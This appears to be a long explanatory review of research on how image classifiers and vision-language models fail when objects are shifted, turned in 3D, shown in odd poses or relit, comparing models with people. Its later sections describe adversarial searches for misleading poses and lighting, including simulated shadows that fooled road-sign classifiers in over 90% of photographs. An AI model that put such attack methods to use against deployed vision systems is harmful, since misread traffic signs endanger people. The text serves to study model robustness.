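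They still differ, but each now adds up to 3, so a network that sums each one at the end gets the same result for both positions.

The improvement in real networks was modest. Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of a picture. A somewhat wider filter raised consistency from 78.18% to 82.51% for AlexNet and from 89.20% to 91.31% for ResNet-50, which removed about a fifth of ResNet-50's disagreements. In the clips, label changes fell by 22% for shifts and 17% for rotations. ResNet-50's clean accuracy also rose, from 76.16% to 77.04%, even though blurring discards information.

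The effect is limited partly because Zhang left the first shrinking step in ResNet-50 and several other networks unfiltered, since filtering there would have taken too much computation. Azulay and Weiss give a more basic reason, which is that a network's nonlinear steps can bring back the fine detail that the blur removed. In their example, a single spike and a shifted copy of it are blurred and sampled to give 0,4,4,0 and 1,6,1,0. Both add up to 8, as they should, but if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6. When they tested Zhang's networks on small pictures with a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

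Removing the shrinking steps altogether does work. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without them on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures only 32 pixels wide. It was about 80% accurate, similar to an ordinary version, and shifts had no effect on its answers, even for pictures at sizes that never appeared in training. This is strong evidence that the shrinking causes the sensitivity to shifts, which supports the second explanation. The approach takes too much computation for larger images.

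How much damage the shrinking does also depends on the training photographs. Azulay and Weiss scored each test picture by its similarity to its ten nearest training photographs. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most similar pictures, but it changed the label of the least similar ones nearly 30% of the time. Training normally includes randomly shifted crops, but these seem to make the networks resistant to shifts only in pictures like the training photographs.

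This complicates the Auburn group's finding that a turn of 8° to 10° is typically enough to cause an error. The group started from random poses that the network had labelled correctly, and didn't report how closely these resembled the training photographs. If many were unusual views, a lack of similar poses in the training photographs could account for part of the apparent instability.

### Turning an object in three dimensions

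Turning an object hides some of its surfaces and reveals others, whereas rotating a photograph only rearranges what is already in it, apart from some loss at the corners. Alcorn and colleagues make this point about Engstrom's experiments. For example, no rotation of a picture of an upright school bus will show the bus's underside. The exception is turning the object about the camera's line of sight, which leaves almost the same surfaces in view.

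To handle 3D rotation, a network therefore has to connect the front of a bus with its side and roof, and ignoring the arrangement of the pixels isn't enough. It can learn those connections only from pictures that show them, so poses missing from the training data explain failures on large turns much better than failures on small shifts.

For small turns, little new surface comes into view. Take a bus of length L and width W, seen from the side by a distant camera. After a yaw of θ, the front takes up this share of its visible width:

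$$\frac{W \sin\theta}{L \cos\theta + W \sin\theta}$$

If a bus five times as long as it is wide turns 10° from a side view, its front makes up about 3.5% of its visible width. That share rises to 17% at 45° and 100% at 90°. If a network recognises the bus from the side but fails after a 10° turn, the newly visible front is unlikely to be the main reason. Instability in the network is a more plausible explanation.

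### Errors inside the training distribution

The two explanations are easier to separate when the training set has no missing poses. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) set up such a test in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (also titled *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search*). They rendered about half a million images of 3D models from 11 categories, drawing the camera and light settings evenly from fixed ranges. The camera could be on any side of the object and tilted at any angle, so an upside-down view was as likely as an upright one. They gave every object the same plain surface so that the networks couldn't rely on colour or texture.

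After training, the researchers took new renders that a network labelled correctly and searched nearby camera settings for an error. Their method, CMA-Search, is an evolutionary search that needs no gradient. It tries a group of settings, keeps the more promising ones and generates new settings around them. The search stays within the ranges used in training, so none of the errors it finds involves an out-of-distribution view. The attack success rates in the table are shares of the correctly labelled starting images.

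| Network | Clean accuracy | Success, camera moved | Success, light changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled (transformer) | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT (transformer) | 58% | 85% | 65% |

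The changes were small. For ResNet-18, the successful camera changes averaged 1.83% of the range of the settings, and the successful light changes averaged 6.52%. The anti-aliased network uses Zhang's filter. The truly shift-invariant network uses the method from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), which achieves exact invariance without blurring by choosing values based on the image. Both networks still failed about half the time when the camera moved, as expected if 3D changes involve more than shifts.

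These results favour instability, but the table can't establish that transformers are inherently less stable than convolutional networks. The transformers may just have learned this task less well. When the camera moved, attack success closely followed clean accuracy, with the most accurate network the hardest to fool and the three transformers, which were the least accurate, the easiest. A network that mislabels a quarter or more of ordinary renders will have many errors close to its correct answers, which makes them easy for the search to find. The link with accuracy is looser for changes of light, where the transformers were still the easiest to fool but the truly shift-invariant network was the hardest.

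The camera settings at which errors occur are better evidence. Madan and colleagues plotted these settings and found no clear pattern. Upside-down and other unusual views did not produce noticeably more errors. In the Auburn study, where the networks had learned from people's photographs, the correct answers clustered around certain angles. The comparison is informal because the objects and networks differ. It suggests that the photographs cause the clustering, and that many scattered errors remain even when every pose is equally common in the training images.

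An evenly sampled training set can still have gaps. Each object appeared in 1,000 images, but a scene has 21 adjustable numbers with one light and 54 with four, so a new render may be far from any training image even when it lies within the sampled ranges. Madan and colleagues studied this with a much simpler task, training networks to sort points into two separate boxes. With 20 coordinates per point, networks that were over 99% accurate still made errors close to nearly every point they sorted correctly, until the training set became very large. With 100 coordinates, they needed almost a hundred times as many training points as with 20, and with 500 coordinates even 10 million points were too few.

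Their explanation is that hardly any training points fall near the edge of a box, so the network draws the edge slightly in the wrong place. This shortage of data may explain some of the apparent instability, but it can't explain all of it. When the researchers retrained one robust network on newly drawn data, the attack success rate stayed low, at 8%, but it rose to 99% when they kept the data and changed only the random numbers from which training starts.

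### Are vision transformers steadier?

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers. A step called attention then passes information between patches. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that the cutting is mathematically equivalent to applying a filter with a stride of 16, so it breaks the sampling rule in a single step. A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels out of each patch and into the next. Many transformers also label each patch with its absolute position, so the same content gets a different description when it moves.

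Michaeli and Soudry tested a transformer called XCiT, which has some convolutional layers. The small version correctly classified 82.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and a random shift left its label unchanged for 91.4% of pictures. They then let an attacker choose from 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, counting a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every shift. Accuracy fell to 70.9%.

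They also built an alias-free version, with filtering around the shrinking and nonlinear steps and a type of attention that treats shifted pictures alike. Its label stayed the same for 99.5% of pictures, and its accuracy fell only from 81.8% on clean pictures to 81.3% under attack. Both versions learned from the same photographs, so the improvement must come from the change in design. The alias-free version took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the other.

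These figures come from shifts in which pixels leaving one side of the picture reappear on the other, which doesn't happen with a camera. Michaeli and Soudry therefore also tested shifted crops, where content leaves the frame. The alias-free network again did best, and a standard ViT deteriorated most. They also tested shifts of a fraction of a pixel, since real objects don't move in whole pixels. An XCiT with adaptive sampling, like that of the truly shift-invariant network, kept its label for every whole-pixel shift but for only 94.0% of half-pixel shifts.

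Training on far larger collections of images doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows a picture for which DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two widely used models trained this way, both give inconsistent answers after a one-pixel shift. The alias-free design addresses such shifts, but its guarantee doesn't cover rotation of either the picture or the object.

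## Do strange poses fool people, and do they still fool newer models?

Given enough time, people recognise familiar objects in almost any orientation. Most of the newer networks that researchers have tested still lose accuracy on unusual poses, although those trained on very large image collections lose much less. In one 2024 comparison, Google's vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people. But that comparison didn't use poses chosen to fool Gemini, and researchers who search for such poses, as the Auburn group did, have continued to find ones that fool other models.

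### Poses that nobody searched for

In 2019, the year of the Auburn group's CVPR paper, Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a test set of photographs showing objects in deliberately varied poses and from varied viewpoints. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *AdvDreamer Unveils* that collecting pictures by hand in this way is expensive and doesn't cover the worst poses systematically.

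A renderer makes it easy to cover poses evenly. Abbas and Deny used one to produce 27,540 images of their 17 objects, turning each object in steps of 2° about one axis at a time. They skipped turns that give ordinary views, such as spinning an upright truck about its vertical axis. They kept an object only if ResNet-50 recognised it in more than 90% of the views within 10° of upright, so the ordinary views were easy by design. On the remaining angles, the 38 networks' accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points.

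The size of the training set made the clearest difference. Networks trained only on ImageNet's million or so photographs did worst, those trained on 14 million did better, and the best were trained on 300 million or more. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. It mattered much less whether a network was convolutional or a transformer, or whether it had learned from labels. The effect of training-set size fits the idea that ordinary photographs leave out unusual poses, since a much larger collection should contain more of them by chance.

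But training on more pictures was not enough. The SWAG networks were trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, 12 times as many as EfficientNet-L2, and did no better. Abbas and Deny point to a difference in training, in which EfficientNet-L2 used rotated and sheared copies of its pictures, while SWAG used only cropped and flipped ones. A smaller EfficientNet with the same training as EfficientNet-L2 did only about as well as many networks trained on far fewer pictures, so network size also mattered. These comparisons use finished networks that differ in several ways at once, so they don't show how much each factor contributes.

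The best network recognised a forklift in all 100 poses of a test that turned the object about two axes, but it mistook a tank turned by 90° for a shield, and a cannon for a harp or a guillotine. Abbas and Deny thought a person would avoid such errors, but they judged this by eye.

Most of the networks did only slightly better on turns in the plane of the picture, which hide no surfaces, than on turns in depth. Unfamiliar orientation must therefore account for most of their loss in performance. The EfficientNets did well when the whole picture rotated, which they had been trained on, but less well when the object turned in depth.

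Every network did worst on objects turned 90° in depth, worse even than on objects turned upside down. One likely reason is that an upside-down truck keeps much of its outline, while a truck tipped on its nose may show only its roof.

The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright while the object turned, which suggests that they were partly recognising the scene. The strongest did better when the background turned too or was plain grey. Abbas and Deny conclude that the mismatch between an upright road and a tilted vehicle made the vehicle harder for these networks to recognise.

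### When several things change at once

Turning an object about all three axes together cost the networks another 6 to 16.5 points compared with turning it about one. Making it smaller as well reduced accuracy further, and a simple rule predicted the result for most of the networks:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{turned and shrunk}) \approx P(\text{correct} \mid \text{turned}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shrunk})$$

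Suppose a network recognises 80% of turned objects at normal size and 70% of upright objects at reduced sizes. The rule predicts that it will recognise 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of objects that are both turned and reduced in size.

We would expect this result if the two difficulties were independent. If instead every image that failed when turned also failed when shrunk, accuracy in the example would stay at 70%. If shrinking removed the details that a network needs to recognise a turned object, accuracy would fall below 56%.

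The rule implies that small weaknesses compound quickly. A network that keeps 90% accuracy under each of ten separate changes would be right only about 35% of the time under all ten. A street scene can combine an odd angle with distance, poor light, rain and a partly hidden object. Abbas and Deny tested the rule only for rotation and size, and they leave open whether it holds for larger combinations. Still, the rule helps explain the very low accuracy in the Auburn study, where the random poses changed orientation, position and distance together.

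### Objects filmed by people

Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on real objects, using 10,000 video frames from Common Objects in 3D (CO3D). Workers filmed each video while walking in a full circle around an object in their own surroundings, such as a toaster, a bench or a bicycle. For comparison, the researchers used photographs of the same ten kinds of object from ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way as ImageNet.

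Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average on the CO3D video frames, compared with 29.5 points lower on the renders. The networks had lost 10.4 points, twice as much as on the video frames, when tested on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 instead of ImageNet's own test photographs. Four of the networks, all trained on very large collections, did nearly as well on the video frames as on the photographs.

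The videos are a much milder test, however. Walking around a parking meter changes the yaw, and perhaps the camera's height a little, but the meter stays upright. Two of the other categories, bananas and broccoli, hardly have a right way up. The 5.2 points are a reasonable guide to how much ordinary changes of viewpoint matter, but the renders are a better guide to cases like an overturned truck.

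### People and networks on the same images

Neither the Auburn study nor Abbas and Deny's study measured how well people do on the same images. Ollikka and colleagues, a Finnish-led group that included Abbas and Deny, did this with 24 people in 2024.

The researchers collected 3D models of 51 kinds of object and rendered each in 180 random orientations without a background. EfficientNet-L2 then labelled all the renders. For each object, they kept one upright view, one turned view that EfficientNet labelled correctly and, where it existed, one turned view that it labelled incorrectly. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six of the objects, which left 147 images.

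Each question offered two answers, the correct one and an incorrect one taken from EfficientNet's guesses. For one view of a canoe, the choices were "canoe" and "toaster". People, five networks trained mainly to classify images, and seven vision-language models all answered the same questions. The comparison left out EfficientNet because the researchers had used it to help choose the images.

| | Upright | Turned |
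|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best of the five classifiers | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of the five classifiers | 99.6% | 67.1% |
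| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With two answers to choose from, pure guessing gets 50%, so the lower scores are worse than they look. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. The expected score is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad k = 2p - 1$$

By this measure, people with no time limit recognized about 98% of the turned objects, and the five classifiers recognized about 34%. The conversion is only rough because the wrong option was one that another network had favored, and these five would often have favored it too.

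The five classifiers got between 91.1% and 100% of the same kind of renders right when the objects were within 10° of upright, so unfamiliarity with computer graphics can't explain their errors on strange poses.

### Did the choice of images favour people?

Nearly half of the turned images were included because EfficientNet had mislabelled them. This lowered the scores of other networks, which tended to make the same mistakes. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the turned views that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2% on those it had got wrong, while people scored about the same on both sets.

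Ollikka and colleagues therefore also compared people and networks on the first group alone. People were nearly always right on this group, while SWAG, again the best of the five networks, reached 82%. This corrects for the bias but probably goes too far, because the group contains only poses that one network had already gotten right.

An estimate for random poses lies between the two. The researchers say that EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses. The earlier study gave this figure as the network's loss of accuracy on unusual poses, but it is adequate for a rough calculation. If the hard images count for 14.5% of the total instead of nearly half, the five classifiers' average accuracy rises from 67.1% to about 76%. The gap between the classifiers and people shrinks by almost a third but remains large.

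The researchers also measured whether two participants failed on the same images more often than their scores alone would predict. Two participants who are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ will both be right or both be wrong on some images by coincidence. Error consistency, κ, removes that share:

$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

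Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of images on which both participants succeeded or both failed. If two participants each score 70%, their results should match on 58% of the images by chance. If they match on 79%, κ is 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who had seen each image for only 40 milliseconds.

Based on selected examples, the researchers suggest that people may rely more on an object's overall shape and the networks more on its details. All the networks labeled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches. Most people identified it correctly even at a glance, presumably from its shape. People did badly on a jellyfish whose outline also suited a lampshade, while the networks could use the pattern on its body. The researchers note that a proper test would change an object's surface and shape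 separately.

The human results mean that strange orientation alone rarely makes an object unrecognisable to people. They don't show what share of the Auburn poses a person could name, because those images included tiny and partly cropped objects, and telling a canoe from a toaster is much easier than naming a canoe without any options.

### Why do people need longer for odd poses?

In the time-limited tests, people saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed at once by a flickering coloured checkerboard. This mask interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. At 40 milliseconds, accuracy on turned objects fell to 69.8%, close to that of the classifiers, while upright objects were still mostly easy to recognise. With no time limit, people took about two seconds to answer.

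In 1985, Pierre Jolicoeur found that the time people need to name a drawing of an everyday object grows in proportion to how far it is turned from upright. A standard image classifier cannot spend longer on a harder picture, because it passes every picture once through the same fixed series of layers.

Ollikka and colleagues discuss several ways the brain might use the extra time. It could gather more evidence from a noisy signal, move the eyes to different parts of the object, or pass information back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Earlier studies suggest that processing runs mostly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds and that masks disrupt the feedback that follows. The improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds fits the feedback explanation, but the experiment recorded only people's answers, which aren't enough to rule out the others.

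Each person answered the timed questions first and then saw the same images again without a time limit, which could have raised the untimed scores. The researchers expected this to make very little difference because the second task was so easy.

### How good was Gemini?

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, within about a point of the human score, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close behind. So at least one 2024 model could name rotated objects nearly as reliably as people could, given two options. This doesn't hold for vision-language models in general, since the seven models' scores ranged from 45.8% to 97.7%.

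It isn't clear why Gemini did better. A vision-language model is given the two options with the picture and might check each against it, whereas a classifier scores its usual 1,000 labels and the experimenter then compares two of them. But GPT-4o and the Claude models were also given the options and did worse. Gemini may have been trained on more pictures of objects in odd poses. Its training data may even have included these objects, since the 3D models were available online. Google has published too little about the training to tell which explanation is right.

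The wording of the question also had some effect. On the images that had fooled EfficientNet, a different prompt lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. The researchers had chosen a prompt that worked well for all the models, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

### Searching for the worst pose again

None of these tests involved searching for the poses at which a given vision model does worst. The Auburn search needed a detailed 3D model of every object, but researchers have since found ways to search without one.

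ViewFool, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues published in 2022, uses many photographs of one object to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that can draw the object from viewpoints nobody photographed. It then searches for viewpoints from which a classifier mislabels the object. Renders from such viewpoints make up the ImageNet-V benchmark. Ruan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ViewFool, say the method needs dense photographic coverage of the object and has trouble fitting the object into a background.

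Their own method, AdvDreamer, needs only one photograph. One program cuts the object out of the picture, and another paints over the hole it leaves. A third, trained on many 3D shapes, estimates the whole object from the visible side. AdvDreamer turns, shifts or resizes this reconstruction, and an image generator puts it back into the scene with suitable shadows. The estimate of the far side is partly a guess, which matters when interpreting the results.

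The search controls six numbers: yaw, pitch, roll, two shifts across the picture and a change of size. Ruan and colleagues limit their ranges to keep the object recognisable to people. To score a candidate image X′, they use the part of a vision-language model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Each possible label $y_i$ becomes a sentence such as "a photo of a chair", and the similarities $s_i$ go through a softmax. The search tries to maximise

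$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_t$ is the similarity to the correct label. A large L means that the picture matches other labels better than the right one.

An evolutionary search like the one Madan and colleagues used looks for a whole region of poses that mislead the model. After each round, it takes the ten poses that misled the model most and starts the next round from the five that look most natural. Fifteen rounds take about 17 minutes per photograph on one graphics card.

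The check on naturalness is needed because the image programs sometimes produce distorted objects, and a distorted chair may fool a model for reasons unrelated to pose. The researchers trained a separate network to score realism and physical plausibility, using 120,000 images that GPT-4o had graded from 1 to 5 and volunteers had checked. The check raised the average grade for realism from 1.60 to 2.52, and for plausibility from 1.39 to 2.57. These grades are still middling, so poor image quality probably accounts for some of the errors.

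The table gives the accuracy of several models on the original photographs, on images with random poses, on ten poses from the bad region, and on the pose at the centre of that region. All the models except GPT-4o classified ImageNet pictures. GPT-4o answered questions about pictures from a different collection.

| Model | Original | Random poses | Bad region | Centre of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
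| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 96.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 18.7% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 84.0% | 57.0% | 52.2% | 18.7% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Poses found by the search lowered OpenCLIP's and BLIP-2's scores far more than random poses did. Random poses lowered the smaller OpenCLIP model's score by 35 points, and the search's central pose lowered it by another 45. The larger OpenCLIP model did no better, despite having about 17 times as many parameters.

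Random poses accounted for 19 of the 25 points GPT-4o lost. Ruan and colleagues couldn't search GPT-4o directly, so they optimised the images against another model, OpenAI's CLIP, and relied on the effect transferring to GPT-4o. The result is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4o's worst poses, which might be quite different.

They also report a drop "approaching 50%" in GPT-4o's performance at describing pictures. On their main measure, in which GPT-4 scores each description out of 30, GPT-4o's score fell from 25.0 to 16.1 (36%) on one collection and from 24.9 to 14.6 (41%) on another. Random poses again account for much of both drops.

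### From the reconstruction to the real object

Ruan and colleagues tested whether the bad poses also fool models in the physical world. They ran AdvDreamer on a photograph of each of 12 household and traffic objects, then filmed the real objects in the poses it found, producing 3,807 frames.

OpenCLIP recognised all 12 objects in ordinary photographs and none in AdvDreamer's images. In the films of the real objects, it was right 51.3% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 answered 83.3% of multiple-choice questions about the objects correctly in ordinary views, 25.0% in AdvDreamer's images and 33.6% in the films.

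The poses do cause errors with real objects, but for OpenCLIP about half of the effect disappeared. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences in the data and to changes in the camera's settings. Flaws in the reconstructed objects, such as an invented far side, are another likely cause, since real objects don't have them. The researchers also did not test real objects in random odd poses for comparison, so it is impossible to say how much of the remaining effect came from the search. The 3,807 frames show only 12 objects, and neighbouring frames look almost the same, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,807 different objects would be.

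The group combined generated images and frames of real objects into a 215-picture benchmark, MM3DTBench. Models either choose an answer or describe the object freely, and GPT-4 marks the answers. Most of the 13 models scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30.0%. Because the benchmark contains only pictures selected for difficulty, its scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a model fails.

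### Good on average, bad in the worst case

Gemini's 97.7% and OpenCLIP's 18.0% differ in what they measure as well as in the model tested. Gemini's figure is average accuracy, which is how often a model is right over many poses. OpenCLIP's is worst-case accuracy, which gives no credit for an object if even one allowed pose causes an error, so it can never be higher than average accuracy over the same poses.

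Suppose that a model fails on a small share q of an object's poses. Someone who tries n random poses will find at least one failure with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A model that is right in 98% of poses has q = 0.02. Two hundred random attempts have about a 98% chance of finding an error, and attempts take seconds with a renderer. A guided search usually needs fewer. Some objects, like the forklift that EfficientNet-L2 always recognised, may have hardly any bad poses, while others have many.

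Ollikka and colleagues tested each object in at most two turned poses and didn't search for poses that Gemini gets wrong. Its score therefore doesn't show whether there is some pose in which Gemini would misidentify almost every object, or whether this is true of only a few objects.

The 18.0% accuracy is for the pose at the centre of the region that AdvDreamer found within the limits on naturalness, and a longer search might find a pose with even lower accuracy. Accuracy averaged 54.0% over poses drawn from the region, and the attack success rate fell further when the researchers sampled more widely around it. The most damaging poses seem to occupy a small space, so someone holding a real object by hand could easily miss them.

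### Naming an object and judging how it is turned

In tests from 2026, newer vision-language models were poor at judging orientation. This is a different ability from naming a turned object. To name a chair in any pose, a model has to give the same answer whichever way the chair faces, so it can ignore the orientation information it would need to judge the pose. A robot that picks up a mug by the handle needs both abilities.

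Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, tested 24 models on a benchmark called DORI. It has 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 pictures, of which 37% are natural and the rest simulated. Some questions are coarse, such as whether a car faces towards or away from the camera, and others are fine, such as the angle at which it stands. A box marks the object each question is about, so the model doesn't have to find it in a cluttered scene.

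The best scores were 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the fine ones, compared with 25.7% and 16.5% for random answers. GPT-4o had the best fine score, but the same study ranks it last of seven models on the coarse questions, with 19.0%. It is hard to see how a model could be best at estimating angles yet worst at telling front from back, so the rankings of individual models should be treated with some caution. Using the next-best fine score in that ranking, GPT-5-mini's 42.9%, would barely change the overall result.

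People did better, but by less than the headline scores suggest. Fourteen experts got up to 92% right on a smaller set of questions with only three options, one of which was always "Cannot be determined". On that easier version, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.4% on the coarse questions and 68.2% on the fine ones, roughly 20 points behind people.

One group of questions asks whether an object is in its canonical pose and how to return it to that pose. On the coarse version, the closed commercial models scored between 5% and 22%, below the roughly 35% expected from random answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of these models, scored 22%, although it had named 96.6% of the turned objects in the earlier test. The two tests used different pictures and questions, but the contrast suggests that a model can recognise a tilted object without being able to report that it is tilted.

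Tasnim and colleagues blame the usual way of training these models, which rewards matching a picture to its caption. Captions seldom mention angles, so this training does little to preserve information about them. But when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 27,000 of their questions, its accuracy on other DORI questions rose by 37 to 43 points.

A smaller experiment tested whether models could follow a rotation. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) gave several models a standard puzzle in which they had to pick which of three stacks of cubes was not a rotated version of the original. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, was right 50.0% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 was right 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people scored about 79% in an earlier study. With only 40 puzzles, the margin of error on GPT-5.2's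 score is about 15 points either way.

The researchers then let GPT-5.2 use a program that turned the stacks on request and returned pictures. Its score rose only to between 50% and 62.5% over ten runs. But when a reset command brought matching stacks into exactly the same view, it got between 85% and 97.5% right. GPT-5.2 could therefore compare aligned pictures easily but had difficulty working out how to align them.

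They also showed GPT-5.2 pairs of pictures in which an object had turned by 15° in one of six directions. It named the direction correctly only when the object turned to the right, and that may have been luck, because it answered "right" four times out of six. For a downward turn it answered "up", on the grounds that the top was visible.

Stacks of identical cubes have no names or familiar upright position, so these results don't show whether GPT-5.2 would recognise a bus on its roof. VGGT, a transformer trained to work out camera positions, found the correct rotation for 41 of 80 pairs of stacks, while GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, found it for 14 with the turning program. In a further test, VGGT handled every turn about the vertical axis but failed on most views that were upside down or strongly tilted to one side. Hayashi and Hirata attribute these failures to training on upright scenes,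 much as Alcorn and colleagues had suggested for the classifiers that misnamed a tilted bus.

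## Can a change of light alone cause a misclassification?

A change of light can make a model mislabel an object that nobody has moved or touched. In one outdoor test, the shadow of a piece of cardboard made a classifier misread a speed limit sign in every frame of a video. But most of the high success rates were measured on edited image files, and attacks that add light to a scene usually weaken in daylight.

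### How light becomes pixel values

The brightness that a camera records depends on how much light reaches a surface, how much of it the surface reflects, and how the camera processes what arrives. For a matt surface lit by distant lamps, a simple model is

$$I = g\Big(t\,\rho \sum_j E_j \cos\theta_j\Big)$$

The reflectance ρ is the share of the light that the surface reflects. $E_j$ is the strength of lamp j, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between its light and a line perpendicular to the surface. The exposure t is how long the camera collects light, and g is the camera's later processing, such as colour balance. The equation applies separately to red, green and blue.

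The camera receives only the product of reflectance and light, so grey paint in strong light can produce the same pixel values as white paint in weak light. Suppose a sign's white paint reflects 80% of the light and its black letters reflect 5%. Halving the light on the whole sign leaves the white 16 times as bright as the black, and a longer exposure restores the original picture. A shadow across half of the sign is a bigger problem, because it creates an edge in the white paint that no exposure setting removes. The Auburn group used three lighting levels that changed only the overall brightness, so it didn't test such edges.

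A change of light also alters thousands of pixels together, often by large amounts. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) give an example in which the largest change to any pixel value was about 82% of the full range, or more than 200 of the 255 brightness steps. The picture looked far more realistic when they made a change of this size by relighting the object than when they changed the pixels individually.

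### Relighting a whole scene

Liu and colleagues searched for lighting that would make ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel a rendered object. They described the light from all directions with spherical harmonics, which are smooth patterns on a sphere that can be added together, much as sine waves can to make a sound. This took 49 numbers for each of the three colours. Using only smooth patterns keeps the lighting fairly natural.

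Their renderer calculates exactly how each pixel depends on these numbers. The search can therefore follow the gradient from the cost C, which falls as the classifier becomes less confident of the right label, back through the image I to the lighting U:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial U} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial U}$$

A search usually took a few seconds. In one example, the network labelled a T-shirt correctly with 86% confidence under the original light. Under the new light, its top label was "miniskirt" at 28%, with "T-shirt" second at 21%.

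The same lighting often caused errors from other viewpoints. Light optimised for one view of an object caused errors in 29.4% of other views that the network had previously labelled correctly, and light optimised for five views did so in 64.2%. Errors were harder to find when the researchers allowed only lighting from a standard model of the daytime sky, which has three adjustable numbers, so natural daylight seems to give an attacker fewer options. Madan's group later found that small changes to the lights in a rendered scene could cause errors even within the range of lighting used in training.

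The group also photographed real oranges under 500 projected lighting patterns, which they hadn't optimised to cause errors. A classifier with about 77% accuracy on its usual test pictures recognised only 4.6% of these photographs. It isn't clear how much of this failure the patterns caused, because there is no score for the same oranges in plain light. The classifier had learned from tiny pictures, and the laboratory photographs may have differed from these in other ways.

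Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, relit existing photographs instead of renders. They described three soft-edged lamps by their position in the picture, brightness $I_i$ and spread $r_i$. The light at a point z is

$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

The image generator IC-Light then redrew the photograph to match. An evolutionary search like the one in AdvDreamer adjusted the 12 numbers to mislead CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text.

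OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a small version of CLIP, correctly classified 97% of 300 photographs from MS COCO. Its accuracy fell to 71% with randomly placed lamps and 46% with optimised ones, so about half of the drop occurred without any search. Random lighting may be that difficult for the model, but the image generator may also have damaged the pictures while redrawing them. GPT-4o's grades for the pictures' naturalness give some support to the second explanation. On a four-point scale, they averaged 3.65 for the originals, 2.56 for random lighting and 2.11 for optimised lighting.

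Liu and colleagues didn't test real lamps. Their lamp positions are points in a flat picture, so an attacker can't tell from them where to put a lamp in a room. Controlling the light on a whole street would be harder still, so these experiments are more useful for finding which natural lighting might cause errors than for predicting attacks.

### Shadows and reflected sunlight

Shading part of an object is much easier than relighting a scene. In *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), Zhong, Liu and colleagues measured real shadows in 400 photographs. Shaded areas were on average 43% as light as unshaded ones, while the two numbers that describe colour stayed at 99% and 90% of their unshaded values. So to simulate a shadow, they multiplied the lightness inside a triangle by 0.43 and left the colour unchanged.

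They searched for the triangle's three corners by repeatedly querying the classifier and checking its confidence. Their method, particle swarm optimisation, keeps a group of candidate triangles and moves them towards the best ones found so far. It fooled a classifier of US road signs on 98.23% of the test photographs, after an average of 91 queries, and a classifier of German signs on 90.47%, after an average of 127. Even a faint shadow that left 70% of the lightness fooled the US classifier on 72.71% of photographs and the German one on 66.73%. The researchers had removed photographs in which the sign was already dark.

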